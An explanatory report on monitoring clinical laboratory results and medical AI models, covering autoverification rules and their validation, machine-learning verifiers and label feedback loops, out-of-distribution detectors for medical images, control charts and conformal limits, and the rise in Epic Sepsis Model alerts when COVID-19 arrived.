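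Their simulation added the error to all four of the laboratory's instruments at once. A fault in one instrument would affect only about a quarter of the results and take longer to detect. Zhou, Loh and colleagues measured this delay for a moving median of sodium. When one of four simulated instruments read 2% too low, the median delay was fewer than 100 results for a monitor of that instrument alone and 1,922 for a monitor that pooled all four. Yilmaz and colleagues now separate the results by instrument after an alarm, but that can't help if the pooled monitor never raises an alarm. They plan to monitor each instrument separately.

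## Software that releases or holds laboratory results

A busy laboratory produces far too many results for staff to compare each one with control charts, interference indices and the patient's earlier values. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* adds that technologists who review results under pressure get tired and make mistakes. Many laboratories therefore use autoverification, software that sends a result to the patient's record if it passes a set of rules and holds it for a person to review if it fails any. A wrong result that passes every rule reaches the doctor without anyone in the laboratory checking it.

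The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute published a general guideline on autoverification, AUTO10-A, in 2006, and another for particular kinds of test, AUTO15, in 2019. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics of the Croatian Society* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025) cites both and describes the procedure step by step.

### One report through the rules

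Suppose a routine blood test shows that a 61-year-old man in hospital has a creatinine of 118 micromoles per litre, up from 82 three days earlier. The table shows how his report moves through a typical set of rules. The albumin limits are from Rimac and colleagues, and the other numerical limits are illustrative.

| Rule | Condition for release | This report |
|---|---|---|
| Patient details | Age and sex are on record | Pass |
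| Instrument messages | No clot, short sample or measurement error | Pass |
| Control status | Latest control samples are within limits | Pass |
| Interference | Serum indices are below each test's limit | Pass |
| Measuring range | The instrument can measure the value reliably | Pass |
| Critical values | Potassium from 2.8 to 6.2 mmol/L | Pass (4.4) |
| Release range | Creatinine from 45 to 150 | Pass (118) |
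| Delta check | Creatinine has changed by −25% to +40% | Fail (+44%) |
| Consistency | Albumin is 0.25 to 1 times total protein | Pass (0.54) |

The consistency rule works because albumin is part of total protein, so the ratio of albumin to total protein cannot exceed 1. A ratio below 0.25 is possible but rare. Similar rules hold a report if two liver enzymes, AST and ALT, differ by more than a factor of four.

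Rimac and colleagues give every rule equal weight, so eight passes can't make up for one failure and the order of the rules doesn't affect the decision. But the rules differ in how many patients they affect. A failed delta check holds one patient's creatinine result, while a failed control holds every patient's creatinine results until staff fix the instrument. A critical value also needs a person, even when nobody doubts the result, because someone has to tell the doctor immediately.

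The man's creatinine result now goes to a technician, who investigates it like any other failed delta check. *Post-analytical laboratory work* (Lenicek Krleza, Honovic and colleagues, 2019) recommends retesting the previous sample as well as the current one. Suppose the retests give 82 and 117, and the ward says the man has started a drug that can damage the kidneys. The original result was correct, so the laboratory releases it. If a result is still unacceptable after these steps, the laboratory sends the report without it and adds a comment on what to do next.

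### Testing the rules

Rimac and colleagues divide testing into two phases. In the first, staff enter invented results and check that the software releases or holds each one as intended. They check every limit with a value below it, a value above it and the limit itself, and they include absurd ages, missing results and cases that break several rules at once. For 30 laboratory tests that each have a lower and an upper limit, checking the release ranges alone takes 180 invented results. Staff can confirm in this phase that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules are sensible.

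In the second phase, staff review real results by hand and compare their decisions with the software's, while making sure that it can't yet release anything. The results to study most closely are those that the software would have released and a person would have held. Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues (2022), in *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results*, ran 720 test cases and then evaluated about 3.2 million real results. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

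κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters because the software and the reviewer both release most results. If each released 80% at random, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). An observed agreement of 85% would give a kappa of only 0.53.

Manual comparison is slow, so laboratories often check only a small sample. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* describes a trial in which two senior technologists reviewed 151 of the 4,540 results that the software had passed and found none that it should have held. This makes gross failure unlikely, but the true error rate could still be 2%. At that rate, the software should have held about 850 of the 43,224 specimens it released in its first three months of routine use. To show with 95% confidence that the rate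 is below 0.1%, the technologists would have had to review about 3,000 results without finding an error.

Rimac and colleagues recommend that laboratories repeat the tests whenever they change the rules or the analytical process, and at least once a year to begin with. The process can also change without staff knowing. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* describes a laboratory where unstable voltage and changes in the water supply slightly altered some salt results. The changes were too small to fail the delta check, and the release limits were wide, so the software kept passing the results until a manual review found the problem. The laboratory then narrowed the limits to the normal range. This helps only with results near the edge of the range, because a sodium result that should be 139 but reads 141 still passes. A moving average is better suited to detecting such small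 shifts.

Software that releases results in real time must be possible to stop at any moment. The Croatian recommendations don't specify who may stop it, but they make the laboratory manager responsible for approving the system and a team of laboratory staff responsible for monitoring it daily and correcting problems. It would make sense to let someone on every shift stop releases, since this only sends results back to human review, and to require the team's approval to restart them.

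### How small false alarm rates add up

A report has to pass every rule, so each new rule gives a sound report another chance to fail. If k independent rules each have a false alarm rate f, then

share of sound reports held = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 20 independent rules each have a 1% false alarm rate, the chance that at least one of them flags a sound report is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. A laboratory that produces 2,000 sound reports a day would hold about 360 of them. To keep the combined rate at 5%, each rule's false alarm rate would have to be about 0.26%.

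The share of reports held by release ranges grows especially fast as tests are added. Ünlü Gül and colleagues tried three ranges: the normal range, the normal range widened by the allowable error, and the 2nd to 98th percentiles of past results. The percentile range holds 4% of each test's results by design, so it would hold 34% of reports with ten unrelated tests. A range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which Rimac and colleagues give as an example, would hold 65% of those reports.

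Tests in the same report are usually related, however, and the same samples tend to fail several rules. *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* gives release rates for four clotting tests and for whole samples, and the thyroid study gives them for five hormone tests and for whole samples. The middle row of the table is the product of the single-test rates, which is what the whole-sample rate would be if failures were unrelated and every sample had every test.

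| | Clotting, July 2017 | Thyroid, March to June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Release rate for single tests | 92% to 94% | 83% to 91% |
| Whole samples, if failures were unrelated | 75% | 56% |
| Whole samples, actual | 78% | 75% |

The clotting tests behaved almost as if they were unrelated. The thyroid tests overlapped much more, probably because one disorder of the gland changes several hormone levels at once. A laboratory therefore has to run the full set of rules on past reports to predict its workload, because the single-test rates aren't enough.

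Over six months, the clotting system released results for 78.9% of 83,699 samples, so both systems left roughly a fifth to a quarter of the work to people. A higher release rate isn't necessarily better, because the simplest way to raise it is to widen the limits. Rimac and colleagues advise setting a target percentage in advance, which could tempt a laboratory to do this, though they recommend a modest target for a first system.

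### Which rules to remove

When a laboratory decides whether to drop a rule, it helps to count the reports that only that rule holds. If 500 reports a month fail a rule and other rules would hold 450 of them, dropping it saves only 50 reviews a month.

After the thyroid system went into routine use, staff reviewed 381 of the specimens it had held. Only 36 (9.4%) had been held solely because a hormone level was outside its release range, and the rest needed a repeat test or further review. If those 381 are typical, abolishing the range rule would remove a check on extreme values and raise the release rate only slightly, from 75.2% to about 77.5%.

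A laboratory can also replace a rule that doesn't suit its patients. *Establishing and validating of an laboratory information system‐based auto‐verification system* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes how a cancer hospital in Beijing adjusted its release ranges three times and replaced the usual delta check with a comparison with the patient's own highest and lowest past results. If a patient's ALT has ranged from 30 to 200 during treatment, a result of 180 passes the new rule even when the previous result was 40, whereas most delta checks would hold it. These limits can only widen as a patient's history grows, so a sample from another person becomes more likely to pass.

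Yan and colleagues tested their rules on 121,123 samples from 2016 that staff had already reviewed, then validated the final version on 140,113 samples from 2018. Using old samples lets a laboratory see what each change to the rules would have released before it affects anyone. But reviewers will have missed some faults in the old samples, and a rule that catches them will seem to raise false alarms.

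### False releases and false holds

Autoverification can release a faulty report (a false release) or hold a sound one (a false hold), and adding the two kinds of mistake together is misleading. If 100 of 10,000 reports are faulty, software that releases everything makes 100 mistakes and is 99% accurate. Software that holds 90 of the faulty reports and 10% of the sound ones makes 10 false releases and 990 false holds, so it is only 90% accurate. Yet the second is better for patients if a false release does more than 11 times as much harm as a false hold, because it avoids 90 false releases but adds 990 false holds.

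Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad argue for reporting the rates of false holds and false releases separately, because a false hold delays a sound result and adds to the workload, while a false release can mislead a doctor. They describe a verifier that Zhu and colleagues trained on 6,382 reports, using 38 biochemical measures and the patients' demographic details. Given one report that needed a hold and one that didn't, the best version, a random forest, ranked them correctly 98.5% of the time. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and so misses most interactions between them, did so 74.2% of the time.

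In double-blind operational testing, Zhu's system released 88.14% of reports with a false-negative rate of 0.62%, and median turnaround time fell from 89 to 68 minutes. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad don't give the denominator for the 0.62%. A false-negative rate usually means the share of reports needing review that the system released, in which case at most about 7 in every 10,000 reports were false releases. If it instead means the share of released reports that needed review, about 55 in every 10,000 were.

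They also don't report the false hold rate. The system held 1,186 reports in every 10,000, so if 1 report in 100 was faulty, more than nine in ten holds were unnecessary. The held reports were only about 12% of the total, so the median turnaround would have fallen even if they had taken longer than before.

Both rates also depend on which reports count as ones that should be held. Lorde and colleagues describe a verifier by Wang and colleagues, trained on 36,500 samples and tested on another 13,355, for which three practitioners agreed on the labels. They labelled a result invalid if it was implausible, or if someone needed to consider the patient's condition or talk to the doctor. The hold on the 61-year-old man's creatinine was correct by that standard, but a false alarm if the only question is whether the sample was sound.

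A laboratory can set the threshold by first deciding how many false releases it will tolerate, then accepting the workload that follows. *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning*, for example, fixes a high detection rate in advance and then examines how many reports staff would have to review. Farrell's team in Sydney instead fixed the workload, limiting its detector to five samples a week. Fixing the detection rate makes more sense for software that releases results, because nobody else will check the results it releases.

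### Learning from its own decisions

Few laboratories let a trained model decide whether to release or hold a result. Neale, Wong and colleagues (2026) write that meaningful clinical use beyond rule-based autoverification "has remained elusive", partly because the models haven't been robust enough to handle complex laboratory data. An exception is the Mayo Clinic's kidney stone test, where a model identifies what a stone is made of from the infrared light it absorbs.

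Mayo Clinic Laboratories' *New AI-augmented test refines kidney stone analysis* explains that a second technologist previously had to review every result. The team first ran the model in the background for a year while people continued to release the results. According to *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Analyzing Kidney Stone Composition*, an editorial on that trial, the program compared its readings of 81,517 stones with those of the technologists, and an independent technologist settled the disagreements. The laboratory corrected reports nearly eight times as often as in the year before, because the model exposed human errors, many of them typing mistakes, that two people had missed.

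*AI-Augmented Kidney Stone Composition Analysis with Auto-Release* (Day, Rokke and colleagues, 2024) covers the model's first six months of live use. The laboratory analysed 44,830 stones, of which 92% were eligible for the model. It released results for 45% of the eligible stones, or 41% of all stones, without human review. Incorrect results appeared to fall by 40% compared with the same months a year earlier, but the true fall may be smaller because errors are less likely to be found in results that nobody reviews.

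Day and colleagues later found a problem with retraining a system already in clinical use, probably the kidney stone system, since many of the same people wrote both papers. They called the problem a label feedback loop. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad explain that the model had influenced people's classifications, which then became part of the retraining data. Those classifications also affected how well the updated model appeared to perform.

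Suppose a model is wrong on 40 of 1,000 results. Staff see its answers, correct 24 of the errors and accept the other 16. The records then contain 16 wrong labels, all of which agree with the model. Measured against those records, the model seems to make 24 errors instead of 40. Suppose a better model makes only 20 errors and gets those 16 results right. Its 16 correct answers don't match the records, so it seems to make 36 errors. The laboratory would keep the worse model, or train the new one to repeat the old one's mistakes.

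Automatic release strengthens the feedback loop. If the laboratory treats released results as confirmed, their labels always match the model's decisions, and its false releases become examples of sound results in the next training set. Handwritten rules aren't trained this way, but a laboratory that sets its limits from the percentiles of past released results has a mild version of the same problem. Results outside the old limits are less likely to have been released, so the new limits may be narrower without good reason.

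Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad suggest testing later versions on independent data that people have reviewed. This only works if the reviewers don't see the model's answer first. The silent year at Mayo produced such labels, but they will become less representative as instruments and patients change. A laboratory can keep collecting new ones by sending a random sample of automatically released results to a technologist who doesn't know what the model decided. Mayo analyses more than 90,000 stones a year, so if it still releases 41% automatically, reviewing one in 30 of those would add about 1,200 readings a year.

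## Out-of-distribution detectors for medical image classifiers

A program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays will also give a pneumonia result for an X-ray of a knee, because it can't give any other kind of output. Laboratory software can hold a potassium result that no living patient would have, but no single pixel value is implausible in that way, so an input check for images has to score the whole image by how much it differs from the training images and hold it if the score passes a threshold. Researchers call this check an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector.

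### Four ways to score an image

An image classifier first turns an image into hundreds or thousands of numbers, called features, which training shapes to separate the classes. A final layer combines the features into one raw score for each class, and the softmax turns the raw scores into percentages. A detector can use the features, the raw scores or the percentages. The four detector scores below are all higher for less familiar images.

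The simplest uses the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016. If p_k(x) is the softmax output for class k,

score = 1 − max_k p_k(x)

This assumes that the classifier will be unsure about an unfamiliar image, which is often false.

The energy score uses the raw scores f_k(x) instead:

energy = −log Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

The softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, while energy also depends on their size. An image with raw scores of 8 and 2 and an image with raw scores of 3 and −3 both get a softmax output of 99.8%, but their energies are −8 and −3, so the second image counts as less familiar. Using energy this way assumes that familiar images produce larger raw scores, which training doesn't guarantee.

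The other two scores use the features, z(x). A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance to the k-th closest training image:

score = ‖z(x) − z₍k₎‖

It makes no assumption about the shape of the data, but it needs enough training images to cover the normal variety, and it treats every feature as equally informative. The Mahalanobis detector takes the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average μ_c:

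score = min_c (z(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z(x) − μ_c)

It assumes that the features of each class form a multidimensional bell curve, and that all classes have the same spread.

### What the usual measures leave out

Researchers mostly compare detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen OOD image scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

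The meaning of a second measure, the false positive rate at 95% (FPR@95), depends on which class counts as positive. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 detectors on medical images in *OpenMIBOOD*, and Islam, Panambur and colleagues (2026) tested a newer one in *CLASP*. The table compares their conventions with the one Li and colleagues used for photographs.

| Source | Positive class | Meaning of FPR@95 |
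|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Familiar images | Share of OOD images accepted when the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones |
| Gutbrod and colleagues | OOD images | Unclear |
| Islam and colleagues | OOD images | False alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of OOD images |

Gutbrod and colleagues count OOD images as positive, but define FPR@95 at the threshold where 95% of familiar images are classified correctly. Taken literally, this definition would fix the false positive rate at 5% for every detector. The AUROC is unaffected because it is the same whichever class counts as positive.

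Neither measure depends on how common OOD images are, so neither is enough to calculate the share of flags that will be correct, called the positive predictive value (PPV). Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 90%, and the scores of familiar and OOD images follow bell curves with equal spread. It then catches 57% of OOD images at a false alarm rate of 5%, or 30% at a false alarm rate of 1%. If 1 image in 1,000 is OOD, the PPV is about 1% at the first threshold and 3% at the second.

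Measures that depend on the base rate can also mislead, because benchmarks contain far too many OOD images. Gutbrod and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals mostly see familiar images, but in their three benchmarks the average shifted or OOD dataset is 3 to 59 times as large as the set of familiar test images. A detector with an 80% detection rate and a 20% false alarm rate has a PPV of 99.6% when OOD images outnumber familiar ones by 59 to 1, but only 3.9% when 1 image in 100 is OOD.

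### Images only slightly unlike the training data

Images unrelated to the model's task are the easiest for detectors to reject. Near-OOD images, which resemble the training data but differ in some way that matters, are a harder and more useful test. Gutbrod and colleagues trained one classifier to recognise dividing cells in tumour tissue, one to identify the instrument in videos of gallbladder surgery, and one to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing in brain scans. Their near-OOD images included other tumours from people and dogs, other operations, and brains with strokes or tumours. The table gives the AUROC for near-OOD images.

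| Detector | Tumour cells | Surgical video | Brain scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 56% | 50% | 54% | 53% |
| Energy | 57% | 40% | 49% | 49% |
| Nearest neighbours | 62% | 55% | 98% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis, last feature layer | 63% | 76% | 96% | 79% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 92% | 97% | 99% | 96% |

The two scores based on the classifier's output did about as well as guessing. Energy's 40% on surgical video means that OOD images tended to score as more familiar than in-distribution ones. When the classifier identified a grasper, its average confidence was 79% in ordinary test images and 94% in videos of robotic surgery on pigs, which feature different instruments.

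Gutbrod and colleagues call the 96% in the last row potentially misleading. This detector combines distances from many layers of the network, with weights chosen using examples of OOD images. The early layers respond to edges and colours, which change with the scanner and the tissue staining. When only the type of tumour changed, and the scanner and hospital stayed the same, the detector did much worse, so it was mostly detecting how an image had been made. The team also tuned the detectors' settings on images from the same near-OOD datasets, which a hospital can't do if it doesn't know what will go wrong.

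The results are also a reason not to choose a detector by its performance on ordinary photographs. On ImageNet, scores based on the classifier's output tended to do better than those based on features, the reverse of the medical results.

Islam and colleagues built their detector, CLASP, on models trained to match medical images with written descriptions. CLASP measures how closely an image matches several descriptions at several layers, adds 32 numbers that summarise the image's visual features, and computes a Mahalanobis distance for the whole list. It needs no examples of OOD images. On near-OOD tumour cells, its AUROC was 87.5%, which fell to 80.2% when correlations between the numbers were ignored. With a different underlying model, the AUROC was 70.6%.

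Even the better version wrongly flagged 31% of in-distribution cells when it caught 95% of the OOD cells. If 1 image in 100 were OOD, 3% of the images it flagged would be OOD (its PPV).

On chest X-rays, the same detector separated adults from children almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.9%. But for adult X-rays with findings absent from the familiar images, the AUROC was at most 66%, and catching 95% of them meant flagging at least 85% of familiar images. The detector also separated scans of healthy brains from scans of brains with tumours almost perfectly, but the two sets of scans came from different collections, so differences in scanning or processing may have helped.

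Larger general-purpose models don't remove the problem. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a benchmark of 3.1 million industrial images, tested three detectors built on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. The detectors performed poorly even on an almond task that the researchers chose for its simplicity.

### A control chart for radiology images

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) applied laboratory control charts to out-of-distribution (OOD) scores, to detect both single OOD images and increases in how often such images appear. Most of the team work at the US Food and Drug Administration.

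For each new image, a neural network computes a list of features, A. The software compares it with B, the average list for familiar training images:

cosine similarity = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The similarity equals 1 if the two lists have the same proportions and is lower otherwise. The team calculated the average and standard deviation (SD) of the similarity among familiar training images, and flagged any new image more than 3 SD from that average.

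| Familiar images | OOD images | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT slices across the body | CT slices in other directions | 98% to 98.5% | 12% to 15% |
| Adult chest X-rays | Other kinds of scan | 98.4% | 0.9% |
| Adult chest X-rays | Children's chest X-rays | 85.4% | 14.9% |
| US chest X-rays | Chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital | 85.2% | 17.4% |

The CT results are given as ranges because the paper's text and tables report different figures. The CT slices were only 28 by 28 pixels, and the networks had trained on labelled examples of both the right and the wrong directions. Such training is a sensible way to catch a known fault, but the results show little about how well the networks would catch unexpected ones. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images, caught only 1.4% of the slices with the wrong direction.

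For chest X-rays, the network had learned only to tell healthy patients from sick ones, so the second row is much better evidence that the method can catch unexpected images. If 1 image in 100 were another kind of scan, the PPV would be about 52% for chest X-rays and 6% to 8% for CT.

Limits of 3 SD should flag only 0.3% of familiar images if the scores follow a bell curve. The CT check flagged about 40 to 60 times as many. The shape of the distribution can't easily explain this, because at most a ninth (11%) of any set of values lie more than 3 SD from their average. The familiar test images probably scored differently from the training images used to set the limits. For chest X-rays, the false alarm rate ranges from 0.9% to 17.4% across tests with different OOD images, although the choice of OOD images shouldn't affect whether the check flags an ordinary adult X-ray. The tests must also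 have differed in their limits, their networks or their familiar images.

The last row raises another problem. If a Spanish hospital installed this check with its American limits, the software would hold about 85% of the hospital's ordinary chest X-rays. That would be useful only if the diagnostic model performed badly there.

To test monitoring over time, Zamzmi and colleagues simulated 60 days with 100 images a day and averaged each day's similarity scores. On day 31, the share of wrongly oriented CT slices rose from 0–1% to 3–5%. A CUSUM chart, which adds up small deviations as it does for control samples, raised an alarm on day 33. A chart with 3 SD limits on the daily average raised one on day 34, but the averages on most later days were just inside the limits. In a test with other scans mixed in among chest X-rays, the CUSUM chart raised an alarm on the day of the change. It also quickly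 detected the arrival of children's X-rays, but it had raised several false alarms before then.

A CUSUM chart detects an increase in out-of-distribution (OOD) images sooner when their scores are further from the average. If the share of OOD images rises from 0.5% to 4%, a day's 100 images will include an average of 3.5 more of them. If each scores 8 SD from the average, the daily average moves by 0.28 SD, or 2.8 times its standard error, and a CUSUM with common settings detects the change in about two days. If each scores only 2 SD from the average, detection takes about two weeks.

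*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024, preprint) tested several values of k, the deviation left out of the CUSUM each day. Raising k from 0.1 to 0.75 lengthened the detection delay from two days to four for CT and from one to two for chest X-rays. No setting caused a false alarm, but 30 sound days are too few to prove much, because a chart that averaged one false alarm every ten days would still have about a 5% chance of raising none.

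Zamzmi and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept. They simulated the stream of images, treated slices from the same patient as separate cases, and didn't study what a hospital should do after an alarm. The chart can't identify the cause of a change. An alarm that coincides with children's X-rays might reflect the patients' age, the hospital they came from or the equipment. The method takes its limits from training images, although Zamzmi and colleagues write that the limits adjust to incoming data. Fixed limits are safer, because limits that followed the incoming data would come to accept a slow drift.

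### Setting the false alarm rate without a bell curve

Conformal prediction sets a limit from the ranking of scores, so their distribution doesn't matter. Burger (2025), in *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction*, applies it to factory control charts, and the same steps work for images. The developer sets aside n sound images that the network did not train on, and scores them with the detector. For a new image with score s, the conformal p-value is

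p = (1 + number of set-aside images that score at least s) / (n + 1)

The check holds the image if p is no larger than α, the chosen false alarm rate. With 999 set-aside images and α at 1%, it holds a new image if at most 9 of them score at least as high as the new one. If the new image is also sound and comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top 10. Matching the 0.27% false alarm rate of 3 SD limits requires at least 370 set-aside images.

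The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the set-aside and new images is equally likely. A new scanner or a change in which patients the hospital treats breaks this condition. Using training images as the set-aside images also breaks it, because the network has adapted to them and they appear less anomalous than new images. Exchangeability can also fail when several slices come from the same patient. These slices resemble each other, so a thousand slices from ten patients reveal little about how much an eleventh patient's slices will differ.

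Even when the condition holds, the guaranteed false alarm rate of 1% is only an average over all the sets of images that the developer might have set aside. With 999 images, the actual rate typically differs from 1% by about 0.3 percentage points. The rate can also vary between groups of patients. If 90% of patients have a false alarm rate of 0.5% and the other 10% have a rate of 5.5%, the overall rate is still 1%. The guarantee doesn't cover the detection rate, so a detector that gave every image a random score would satisfy it.

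Burger simulated shifts in a process and reports that the conformal chart flagged more of the shifted points than a standard chart, even when the data followed a bell curve. The two charts should perform about equally on such data if their false alarm rates are equal, so the extra detections may have come from a slightly looser limit. The benefit is clearer for skewed data, where the false alarm rate of 3 SD limits can be several times the intended 0.27%. For example, it is about 1.8% for exponential data, in which small values are common and large ones increasingly rare.

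If a check is set to hold 1% of sound images but begins to hold 4% of all images, either faults have become more common or the sound images have changed. Staff then need to look at the held images to find out which.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Li and colleagues argue that better thresholds can't fix these detectors, because the scores measure the wrong thing. Softmax and energy scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which familiar class to choose. Feature distances measure whether the features are unusual. Neither is the same as whether an image came from a different source. By Bayes' theorem, with b as the base rate,

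odds that x is OOD = p(x | OOD) / p(x | familiar) × b / (1 − b)

A detector built only from familiar images can estimate how likely a value is among familiar images, but not how likely it is among out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −2 and 2 are equally rare in the familiar data. But 2 is about 7 times as common in the OOD data as in the familiar data, while −2 is about 400 times less common.

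They found the same problem in real networks. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 54%, barely better than guessing, because the network's training had not required features that separate dogs from cats. In larger networks, useful features were often present but hidden among irrelevant ones. Using OOD examples to choose the best features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best features for one kind of OOD image worsened detection of other kinds.

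Common remedies had similar limits. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards, porcupines and a third class for anything else, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the third class. It classified bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters and mice. Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a large set of OOD images. This improved detection in most tests, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on objects from known classes that looked different from the training images.

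Li and colleagues claim that some of the error is irreducible, but they estimated it by training a linear classifier on familiar and OOD features. A more flexible classifier might separate the two groups better, which weakens their claim. Larger models also help. On the hardest photographs in the study, a detector based on the highest raw score caught 15% of OOD images with the smallest network and 55% with the largest, at a false alarm rate of 5%. Li and colleagues agree that training on more varied data helps, but point out that some of the gain can arise because the training data already included similar images.

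A hospital can also often name the faults it expects, such as the wrong body part or CT direction, and collect examples of them. These examples supply the missing half of the Bayes calculation. Li and colleagues accept that an extra class can work when its examples are representative. The objection remains strong for unexpected faults.

Researchers also disagree about how to handle familiar diseases in unfamiliar-looking images. Li and colleagues would often rather have a model that works on images from another hospital than a check that flags them. A few months earlier, Gutbrod and colleagues argued that medical training data are often too scarce or private to produce such a model, so flagging the images may help more. The better choice depends on how accurate the model is on those images.

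Whether the model classifies an image correctly matters more to patients than whether the image is out-of-distribution (OOD). Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of familiar images and 20% of images from a new scanner, which supplies a tenth of all images. A perfect OOD detector would hold every image from the new scanner. Four fifths of those holds would be unnecessary, and the detector would still miss the 69% of the model's errors that occur on familiar images. Leest and colleagues found that engineers also report harmless shifts and failures that cause no detectable shift.

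An image can also be unusual in a way that doesn't matter for the task. In the surgical videos, detectors often missed moderate smoke, partly because it tended to be in parts of the picture without an instrument. A model that only names the instrument may not need a warning about that smoke, though a model that identifies organs might. Conversely, Li and colleagues found that classifiers are less confident about familiar photographs that contain several objects. Low confidence is poor evidence that such a photograph is OOD, but it is a sensible reason to ask a person to check the answer.

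Developers should test a detector on the model's errors as well as on out-of-distribution images. They can ask experts to label a random sample of the images the detector held and a random sample of those it accepted, then compare the model's error rates on the two samples. If the rates are similar, the detector is adding work without making the model's answers safer.

### Why limits for blood tests are easier to set

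Laboratories also have to distinguish unusual results from wrong ones, but they know much more about what is normal. The metabolic panel used to detect IV fluid has eight tests, so calculating a Mahalanobis distance requires 36 variances and covariances, which a large laboratory can estimate from hundreds of thousands of panels. Gutbrod and colleagues' tumour-cell classifier has 2,048 features, so the same calculation requires about 2.1 million, and the team had only about 1,800 training images.

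If the training set has fewer images than features, some combinations of features don't vary at all in it. The slightest change in such a combination would then make the distance infinite. Islam and colleagues avoid this by compressing the visual features and by using shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance matrix with a simpler one in which the measurements are uncorrelated. Both are reasonable, but they make the distance depend on the developer's choices as well as on the images.

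A blood test's normal variation has a meaning outside any one laboratory. For example, the body regulates sodium tightly everywhere, and researchers can measure how tightly by repeatedly testing healthy volunteers. A learned feature, however, has a normal range only within its own network. Retraining the classifier changes its features, so developers have to set every limit again.

Laboratories also know more about the faults they need to detect than classifier developers do, and can use patients' real results to simulate contaminated samples and swapped tubes. Developers can simulate some image faults in the same way, by rotating a scan or submitting a scan of the wrong body part, but they can't simulate a disease that nobody has thought to include.

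Images have one advantage over blood samples, because a person can often check them at a glance. A radiographer can see immediately that an X-ray shows a knee, whereas staff may need a blood group test to confirm that a tube was swapped. An unfamiliar disease on an otherwise ordinary chest X-ray is much harder to recognise, and current detectors are also most likely to miss this kind of OOD image.

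## Monitoring the inputs of clinical prediction models in use

Hospitals use clinical prediction models to warn staff about patients who may soon get worse. A model may recalculate every patient's risk several times a day from dozens of values in their records, so nobody can check its inputs at a glance the way a radiographer can check an X-ray. If the mix of patients changes, the warnings can become more frequent, less accurate or both, and staff may notice only the extra work.

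### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. More than half of US hospitals use it, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The University of Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported that there were too many alerts.

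*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems before and after the first COVID-19 case. The table gives the combined daily figures for some of the weeks.

| Week beginning, in days from the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
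| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
| −7 | 10,189 | 894 | 8.8% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so many of their healthier patients were gone. Some of the beds went to patients with COVID-19, who often had fever and fast breathing, which are also signs of sepsis. The cancellations can't explain the whole rise in the share of patients with alerts. If they had removed only patients who would not have triggered an alert, the daily number of alerts would have stayed at 953, its level three weeks before the first case. That would have been 14.4% of the 6,634 patients in hospital three weeks after the first case. The actual share was 20.5%, because the number of alerts had risen by 43%.

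A simple control chart would have shown the change before the nurses' complaints led to the pause. With limits set three standard deviations from the average of the eight weeks before the first case, the number of patients would have fallen below its limit of 9,854 in the week of the first case. The share of patients with an alert would have passed its limit of 10.3% one week later. The number of alerts would have stayed just inside its limit of 1,047 until the week beginning on day 21, about when Michigan paused the model, so a hospital that tracked only that number would have learned little beyond what its nurses already knew.

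Eight weeks of data give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the first two alarms crossed the limit by only a small margin. One hospital's figures also fluctuate more than the total for 24 hospitals, and Wong and colleagues found that the alert share changed less consistently at smaller hospitals.

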